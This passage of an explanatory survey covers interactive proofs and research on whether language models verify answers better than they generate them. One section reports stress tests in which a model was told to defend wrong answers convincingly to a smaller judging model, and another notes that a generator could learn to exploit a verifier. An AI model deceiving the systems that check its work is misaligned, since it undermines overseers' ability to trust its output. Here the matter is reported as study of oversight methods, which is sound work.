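Now suppose the prover claims that there are 5 satisfying assignments. It can't send 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it sends another line, such as 3x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend a total of 16 when the true total is 11. It must then send a false polynomial in y, which can match the true one at two numbers at most, and another in z, which can match at one. Unless the verifier picks a matching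 number, it catches the last lie when it works out g. If it picks its numbers at random from 0 to 999,999, it accepts the false claim with probability at most 4 in a million.

The verifier could easily add up eight assignments directly, but the same procedure works for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, where the prover has to add up about 10^30 terms. The verifier asks 100 questions, each answered with a short polynomial, and evaluates g once. If it does its arithmetic modulo a prime slightly larger than 2^100, it accepts a false total with a probability of about 1 in 10^27.

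A formula with no satisfying assignment has a total of zero, so a prover can also use sum-check to convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable. The verifier can do without a short certificate if it can question a sufficiently powerful prover and tolerate a tiny chance of error.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, where a written-out strategy would have to cover an astronomical number of replies. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time. Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE, so such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE and to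 no others. With two provers who can't communicate with each other, the verifier can check even more problems, because it can compare their answers. In *Open No More*, Fortnow recalls proving with László Babai and Lund that it can then check problems that take exponential time even to check in the ordinary way.

### Spot-checking a written proof

Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines and the verifier reads 500 of them, chosen at random. If one line is wrong, the verifier has a 95% chance of missing it. If 100 lines are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Reading a sample therefore works well for proofs with many errors, but a dishonest author needs only one error to write a false proof, and the verifier would probably miss it.

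A probabilistically checkable proof solves this by rewriting the proof so that a single error spreads almost everywhere. The rewriting uses the same fact about polynomials as sum-check. Suppose the original proof is three numbers, 4, 7 and 1. Exactly one parabola has these heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the rewritten proof lists its heights at positions 1 to 100. Changing the 7 to an 8 gives a different parabola. Two different parabolas meet at most twice, so at least 98 of the 100 numbers change.

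The spreading alone isn't enough, since a dishonest author could write down 100 numbers that lie on no parabola. The full construction also randomly tests whether the numbers nearly fit a polynomial of the right kind, and whether the proof that polynomial encodes obeys every rule. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved that any certificate for a problem in NP can be rewritten in this form. The verifier reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, and rejects every false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most one in a million. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but only by a polynomial factor.

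### Delegating a computation

Sum-check as described needs a prover that can do 10^30 steps of work, which no real machine can. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an interactive proof for a more ordinary situation, in which someone pays to run a long calculation on a powerful computer and wants to know that the result is correct. Their prover does only polynomially more work than the calculation itself, and later versions reduce the extra work to a small multiple of that.

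The protocol treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, each using results from the layer below. The prover states the output. One run of sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below, a second run turns that into a claim about the next layer, and so on until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can read. Suppose a calculation has a billion steps in 100 layers of 10 million. Each run has about 48 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each round, so the verifier handles fewer than 20,000 numbers besides the input. The protocol works well when the calculation has few layers and a regular structure. If the billion steps form a single chain, each depending on the one before, there are as many layers as steps and the verifier saves no work.

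Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali found another method in the 1990s. The prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof, sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of it and then reveals only the bits requested for the check. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the proof after seeing the questions, as long as the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write in *How to Avoid Debate* that later protocols of this type are already widely used in practice.

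### Where ordinary arguments fall short

All these methods need an exact specification. The right answer to a matrix product is precisely defined, and sum-check starts from a formula that both sides accept. The methods also need steps that a program can check against the rules. The verifier's choices must be truly random and out of the prover's control until the prover has committed to an answer. Finally, the prover must be able to produce the encoded proof or answer the verifier's questions, which requires much more than stating the conclusion.

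Honest coin flips are easy to arrange, and a capable prover may be available, but ordinary arguments usually lack a specification and mechanical steps. For example, someone could encode an essay on what Metternich intended at the Congress of Vienna as a polynomial, so that changing one word would change nearly the whole encoded file. But the encoding wouldn't expose a false sentence, because no formula tests whether a sentence about Metternich is true.

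The problem remains even if only some of the steps require human judgment. Chen and colleagues give the example of checking a long legal contract, where people decide whether each passage is correct. Interactive proofs such as sum-check can't treat those decisions as steps, because the protocol needs their values at inputs such as x = 5, and a lawyer who can say yes or no to a clause has no answer there. Researchers proposed debate between two AI systems partly to get around this. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no single-prover method covers every calculation with such steps. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all.

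They also show that one prover is enough when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it holds even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgments and would survive 100 errors. To reach a false conclusion, a prover must falsify more than 100 judgments, and a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include one of them. Robustness makes cheating detectable from a small sample, as the encoding does in a probabilistically checkable proof. Because later questions can depend on earlier answers, the full protocol also requires the prover to commit to its questions and answers first by sending short checksums of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random mistakes but not with a mistake that most people make.

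### A person questioning a language model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the theory to a person deciding whether to believe a language model. Classical verifiers carry out every check perfectly, but a person may misread a table or lose concentration, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question. The claim stays fixed while the person asks for details and checks them over a limited number of rounds.

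The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time a check passes, they divide the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass it, allowing for human error. They reject the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, they accept only when the score reaches 20. In one round of Freivalds' test, carried out correctly 99% of the time, a false claim passes with probability at most 0.505, so each pass roughly doubles the score. If the claim is false, the score doubles at most about half the time and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, whatever the model outputs.

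More rounds make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. Zhang and colleagues work through an example with 20 × 20 matrices, aiming to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. Their formulas guarantee both only with exactly five rounds. Four rounds could accept 6.5% of false products, while six could reject more than 10% of true ones. A person who spent the same effort multiplying the matrices directly might accept 6.2% of false products, which misses the target. But Zhang and colleagues assumed these human error rates rather than measuring them, and if they assume that direct multiplication is half as demanding, it also meets both targets.

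Their other example shows the importance of a good test. A conference organiser wants to check a language model's claim that a ten-session timetable has no clashes, which means that 100 requirements hold. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement fails, a round finds it with probability 0.9%, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row to reach a score of 20. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if done without mistakes, would show whether there is a clash. Random checks are inefficient here because the timetable is not encoded in a way that would spread a single clash across it. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who follows up suspicious answers in most rounds and checks a random requirement in only a fifth. The guarantee then requires 1,663 passed checks, because a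 follow-up question has no known chance of finding a clash.

They tested the idea only with language models in both roles. One model answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer, while another could accept it, reject it or challenge the weakest part. The judging model didn't follow the scoring rule or carry out the prescribed checks, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply to these results. On 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 judged answers from Anthropic's larger Sonnet 4.6. The answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. A pair of OpenAI models gave a similar result. For a pair of Google models, the difference was only 6.6 points and could have been due to chance.

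In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 questions. Haiku 4.5, the judge, accepted 12 of these answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and asked it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), an increase small enough to be chance. Rejecting over 90% of deliberate falsehoods is encouraging, but soundness depends on how the judge handles the best possible deception, and the tests used only two simple instructions.

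The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many disciplines. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25% of its right ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.

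## Do language models judge answers better than they produce them?

Haiku 4.5 filtered Sonnet's answers well on GPQA questions, but its filtering made the results worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Studies also disagree sharply on whether language models judge answers better than they produce them, partly because the studies use three different measures.

### Three measures

Generation accuracy, written J(f), is the share of a generator f's answers that are right. The second measure is the verifier's balanced accuracy:

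½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

Selection gain is the rise in accuracy when a verifier g filters the generator's answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this formula with a question about how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The correct answer is $10, and the generator answers the question five times.

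| Answer | Right? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | Accept |
| $10 | Yes | Accept |
| $6 | No | Reject |
| $10 | Yes | Reject |
| $8 | No | Accept |

Three of the five answers are right, so generation accuracy is 60%. The verifier keeps three answers, two of which are right, so accuracy among the kept answers is 66.7%, a selection gain of 6.7 points. The verifier accepted two of the three right answers and rejected one of the two wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 58.3%. The judgments improve the answers here, even though comparing 58.3% with 60% would suggest that judging is slightly harder than producing.

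The measures give different results because a verifier can help without being as accurate as the generator. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). This is higher than p whenever a is larger than b, which is equivalent to the verifier having a balanced accuracy above 50%.

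A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 70%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the verifier's balanced accuracy is 25 points below the generator's accuracy, but keeping only the answers it accepts still raises accuracy to 97.4%. If the generator is right only 20% of the time, the verifier's balanced accuracy is 50 points above the generator's accuracy, and the same filtering raises accuracy to 33.3%. One model could easily produce both results, the first on an easy test and the second on a hard one.

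Verification accuracy can also make a verifier look more useful than it is. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly. A verifier that accepts every answer to the first and rejects every answer to the second is always correct, but its selection gain is zero, because the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. Its verdicts separate the easy question from the hard one, but they don't help choose between two answers to the same question.

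### Judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic measurement of the gap by comparing answers to the same question. They called the gap the "generator-discriminator gap", a name they credit to Alex Gray.

The OpenAI team trained the same language models to summarise one aspect of a text, say whether a summary contained a flaw, and write critiques pointing out specific flaws. For example, one summary of a story about a king gave its setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The team also used four tasks that a program can score: adding six-digit numbers, solving 3-SAT formulas, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a passage. For 3-SAT, a critique is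 a clause that the proposed assignment fails to satisfy.

They measured producing by the average quality of a single answer. To measure judging, they had the model write two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. To measure critiquing, they had the model write critiques of the answers, had a person or a scoring program decide whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

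Choosing an answer by the model's own verdicts or by its critiques generally beat taking a single answer, except when the model couldn't do the task at all. Choosing by verdict gave better answers than choosing by critique on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse ones on addition and the reading questions. On summaries, critiquing lagged behind judging by about the same amount across five models of increasing capability.

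Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. They also noted that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have flaws, and so give a correct verdict without finding any flaw.

Critiques are more useful for oversight than bare verdicts because a person can check them. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had the model's critiques. To test whether these flaws were real, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers, so the help didn't simply make people accept more complaints. But the largest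 increase was in minor flaws, and assisted readers still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

### Evidence that judging lags behind

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can choose among their own answers. A model answered each question several times, then picked the answer it judged best. They measured a form of selection gain by comparing this pick with a random one. In 54 of 56 experiments, covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's pick was not significantly better than the random one. In the worst case, a small Llama 2 model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 37.1% with random picks to 20.2% with its own.

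These measurements are close to those of Song and colleagues where the two overlap, although the findings seem to contradict each other. Song and colleagues found that medium and large models usually gain from filtering their own answers to mathematics problems. Both teams tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the same set of school mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues found changes of −0.6, 0.0 and +2.2 points. Song and colleagues found changes of about +0.3, +1.0 and +3.4 when the models scored answers after some reasoning. In both studies, the gain appears to be small and to depend on the model, and a significance test will often miss it.

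More recent models can do better than chance at choosing among their own attempts at longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks, and several models then tried to pick a successful attempt. A score of 0% means doing no better than a random pick, and 100% means picking a success whenever there was one. Qwen3.5-9B scored 28% on one benchmark and 41% on another when judging its own attempts. The stronger GLM-5.2 scored 65% on the second. Qwen still often failed to pick a success it had already produced.

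In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 13 language tasks, including summarising and continuing a dialogue. On 10 of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. This is a paradox because people usually need to understand a kind of work before they can produce it well, and the models apparently didn't. But a model that judges worse than people can still judge more accurately than it produces. If a person scored 60% at writing answers and 95% at recognising them, and a model scored 80% and 90%, the model would be worse than the person at judging, but both would have a positive gap.

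*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this more directly. Across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. They accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. They verified more accurately when they had a rubric, an explicit list of grading criteria.

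Not every kind of verifier accepts answers so readily. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check other agents' work, then tested these programs on right and wrong solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of the right solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a balanced accuracy of 81%.

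Most of the false rejections the team analysed came from programs that rejected everything. For a task about a customer's credit card, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program whose list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. A generator needs to find only one acceptable solution, while a verifier has to allow for all of them, including ones its author didn't think of.

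### Agreeing with itself

A model can also contradict its own answers. In 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured generator–validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's verdict on an answer matches what the model was trying to produce.

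If the test only asked the model whether its answer was right, a model that always said "correct" would be perfectly consistent. On some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore asked for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, which a consistent model would have to reject. On the others, they asked the model to choose between two texts in random order. A model that ignored the content would score 50% on both kinds of task.

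GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 60% for Alpaca-30B, an open model. GPT-4 scored 95% on factual questions and 62% on puzzles that involved changing one number in a sum to reach a given total. Training Alpaca only on the cases where it agreed with itself raised its consistency to 93% and also improved its answers, without it being given correct ones.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, though. If it names London as the capital of France and then confirms that answer, it is consistent but useless as a check on itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that this kind of agreement was common in six small models that can read images. When the models checked their own answers to questions about medical scans and slides, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

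To test whether the models were just lenient, the team had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for differences in how often each model accepts answers and how often each model's mistakes are accepted. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts another model's error half the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts a similar error of its own about 70% of the time, and 8.53 means about 90%.

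When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. So their agreement with wrong answers comes less from sycophancy than from misreading the image the same way twice. Larger models may read scans better, but any model that checks its work by repeating it is prone to repeating its errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) paired open models as generators and verifiers on nine kinds of task. Using the verifier to select answers helped least when a model checked its own answers, and generally helped most when the verifier came from a different family of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

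### Why the results conflict

A model's score at judging answers can depend heavily on which wrong answers it sees. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the right summary of a news article, and it scored 100% when the wrong options were off topic but 19% when they were subtly wrong. People scored consistently well on both. *Variation in Verification*, a 2026 conference paper covering 12 benchmarks, likewise reports that errors by weak generators are easier to detect than errors by strong ones.

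Errors that a model makes on request are probably even easier to catch. In the consistency experiments, one wrong answer to 89,541 − 9,374 was 98,815. A model can write such an answer on request only if it can already distinguish it from a correct one. But a verifier needs to catch the model's unintended mistakes, which the model judges to be correct.

Chance also affects the comparison, because guessing scores higher on judging than on producing. Someone who knows nothing about a lottery draw will almost never produce the winning numbers, but will average 50% balanced accuracy by guessing whether a proposed set is right. Subtracting one score from the other gives a gap of about 50 points in favour of judging, even though the person has no skill at either task.

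Davidson and colleagues found a real gap beyond this effect when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify answers about the events with the least written about them. With more coverage, they could verify answers they couldn't produce, and with still more they could do both. Whether a study finds a gap for such facts therefore depends on how well known they are.

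Studies also differ in whether the verifier can reason before giving a verdict. When Song and colleagues scored answers by the probability that a model assigned to the word "Correct", some medium-sized models gained nothing from filtering their own answers or did worse. When models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the medium and large ones always gained. But when Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for writing verifiers changed by about a point or less.

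A model that reasons may already check its work while generating an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained more from a separate check of their own work. The newer models' generation accuracy already includes part of the benefit of verification, so the measured gap shrinks even if the models judge as well as before.

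### When checking means solving the problem again

A model that can solve a problem can verify an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. This makes verification accuracy look high without testing whether the model can follow someone else's reasoning. It also gives the model no advantage on problems it can't solve.

Lu and colleagues found larger selection gains on Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. They also say that verifying a matrix product is no easier than computing it. This overlooks Freivalds' test, a faster check, though a model benefits from the test only if it uses it.

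Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test that a model can't pass just by solving the problem again and comparing answers. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right final answer. In some, they shuffled the steps or deleted an essential one. In others, they removed from the question a fact that the solution relied on, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

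Nine leading models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also correctly graded at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions and at least 97.4% of the solutions whose reasoning and answer were both wrong. But GPT-5 detected a flaw in only 51.6% of the damaged solutions with right answers. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

One problem was about a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution claimed that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" required 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

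To show that the correct final answer caused these mistakes, the researchers took damaged solutions that four open models had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed their verdicts in 51% to 87% of cases. They had made the original mistakes despite detailed grading instructions with examples, so a rubric doesn't always help.

The same researchers tested 195 people on the easier problems. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems and spotted 74.5% of the damaged solutions, a much smaller drop than most models showed. They also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving problems. But people did little better than chance at noticing a missing step, and a teacher might reasonably pass some solutions with that flaw. The comparison is also stricter on grading than on solving,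 since the researchers scored the models' own solutions only on the final answer.

Verification adds more when the verifier has to answer a question that the solver didn't. Jin and colleagues tried this with the medical images. When a model had accepted an answer but reached a different one on a fresh attempt, they asked for a single visual detail that would distinguish the two. The model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

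In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) found a larger effect in tax calculations. They inserted contradictions into descriptions of taxpayers, such as saying that a couple files both jointly and separately. Models could decline to answer, but the four most accurate on ordinary cases did so for at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they returned the same tax bill as before the contradiction was added, with no warning.

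When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Across all six models in the study, withholding the answer whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 points. In this check the models judged the question instead of the answer, so they could catch a problem that repeating the calculation would have missed.

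## How does the gap change as models grow and as verifiers are trained?

As language models grow, they get better at both answering questions and judging answers, so the gap between the two abilities can widen or narrow. Training a model to judge also changes the gap, and can make a small verifier as useful as a larger one that wasn't trained to judge.

### Larger generators and larger verifiers

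Song and colleagues tested how selection gain changes with model size, using open base models released in 2023 and 2024. Base models have been pretrained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two sets of math problems, and a verifier judged each answer once.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point from filtering, so the team also measured relative gain, the selection gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% is a relative gain of 25%, because filtering recovers 10 of the 40 missing points. When models scored their own answers after some written reasoning, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation within a family of models added roughly the same amount to relative gain. Plain selection gain did not follow this trend.

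Relative gain can rise even if the verifier's judgment doesn't improve. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Filtering with it lifts one generator from 50% to 66.7%, a relative gain of 33%, and a better generator from 90% to 94.7%, a relative gain of 47%. Tests that change only the generator or only the verifier are therefore more informative, and Song and colleagues ran these too. The table gives selection gains in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on school mathematics, with sizes in billions of parameters.

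| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The largest model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 24.9 points by filtering its answers, but raised its own by only 2.4 points. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Gains mostly rise with larger verifiers and fall with larger generators. When a model checks its own answers, verifier and generator size increase together, and the gain shows no steady trend, at 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points from the smallest model to the largest.

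Song and colleagues report that some small models, namely Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, gained nothing from nearly every method of checking their own answers, although they answered a fair share of the problems correctly. The 3.4-point gain in the table is an exception. Newer small models have similar trouble. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), Qwen models were trained with the help of their own verification. Larger models gained more, and those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters got slightly worse on two of four tests. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 62.2% to 79.0% as the verifier grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

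The kind of task matters as much as size. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% for the largest, but filtering added less than one point at every size. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72B model solved only 8.8%, and filtering its answers added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering, even though checking a Sudoku is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data includes many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku, so only the largest models could reason well enough to check the puzzles.

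### Harder problems and subtler mistakes

A better generator leaves fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch, and those that remain are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers. A 72B Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that all the generators sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model was not simply failing on harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

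At these rates, a better generator can leave more undetected errors. Suppose the weaker model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 100 wrong. The verifier passes 64 of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83 of the stronger model's. The stronger model's output is still better overall, but the verifier catches only 17 of its 100 errors.

Verifiers accepted more right answers as problems got easier, but their false acceptance rate showed no consistent trend. One likely reason they reject more right answers on hard problems is that they often check an answer by solving the problem again, and they are more likely to get a hard problem wrong.

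Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but this depended on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, verification improved steadily with solving ability. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems and was below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems. Replacing a 7B verifier with GPT-4o therefore helped little on very hard problems or with strong generators.

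Weak and medium generators gained the most from verification. On fairly easy mathematics problems, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters trailed the 27-billion version by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that those that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The team also compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions trained further to reason. This training made the models much better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but reduced what they gained from checking their own answers.

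Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the rise in relative gain with pretraining. They point out that Song and colleagues tested older model families, not the newer reasoning models that already check their work as they write. Pretraining a larger base model can therefore increase what it gains from checking itself, while training it to reason can reduce that gain.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

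For facts, the gap depends on what a model has read and when. Davidson and colleagues followed 150 of their invented facts through several stages of training. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models read ten differently worded sentences about each fact but never saw the test questions.

A gap opened because the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. It usually closed with enough training, and sooner in larger models, although the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. Developers usually follow training by watching the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. The loss could fall smoothly while the gap opened and closed, so it would not show which facts a model could recognise but not recall.

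The gap reopened when the team then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts retained more of this ability.

Changing a fact had a stranger effect. Suppose a model has learned that Hoibalbali cures a disease and is then trained only on sentences that name a new cure. When asked for the cure, it gives the new one, but when asked about each one separately, it answers yes to both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new training text never states that the old answer is wrong. Most real updates also leave this out. For example, a company announcing a new chief executive doesn't usually add that earlier articles are out of date.

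Large commercial models show traces of the same problem. The team asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given place in the US singles chart in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song when it had held that place the week before or after than when it was a random song from the top ten.

Recognition can still be useful when recall fails. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 answered correctly about half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

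This is consistent with the near-zero gains on trivia because the two studies tested the verifier differently. Davidson and colleagues gave it the right answer to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had it filter answers that the model itself had produced. A model that can recognise a name but never produces it then has no right answer to select.

Smaller versions of the commercial models, which developers often make by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), had wider gaps. Recall declined most, and the small models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. Giving the models more time to reason didn't close the gap.

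### Training a verifier on outcomes, steps and reasons

The verifiers discussed so far were general-purpose models that researchers simply asked to judge. Researchers can also train a model to judge, and the main training methods differ in the data they need.

The simplest training method, outcome scoring, needs only problems with known final answers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used about 7,500 school mathematics problems to train a verifier to predict whether a solution reached the right final number. Choosing the highest-scored of 100 new solutions improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. With too few training problems, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the right answers instead of learning to recognise correct reasoning.

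"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The paper suggests that the verifier may have been relying on rough signs of quality instead of checking the work thoroughly. Those signs may be good enough for choosing among one model's solutions to school math problems, but a generator trained to satisfy the verifier could learn to exploit them.

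An outcome label doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label individual steps instead. They collected about 800,000 labels, each positive, negative or neutral, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The verifier learned to predict whether each step was correct, and its score for a whole solution was the product of the step probabilities, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, but if one drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

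A step verifier, which judges each step of a solution, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among many solutions from a fixed generator. An outcome verifier, which judges only the final result, did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

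The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their best step verifier in place of human labellers, and training on steps again gave clearly better results. They also found that labels on wrong solutions that a verifier had rated highly were about 2.6 times as useful for training as labels on random solutions. The 2021 and 2023 results no longer reflect what models can do, but the methods remain in use. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training step verifiers without known answers by spending more computation on verification, which avoids the cost of human labels.

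A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. A wrong solution takes 20% off $10 instead of $20. An older kind of verifier, which outputs only a number, scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

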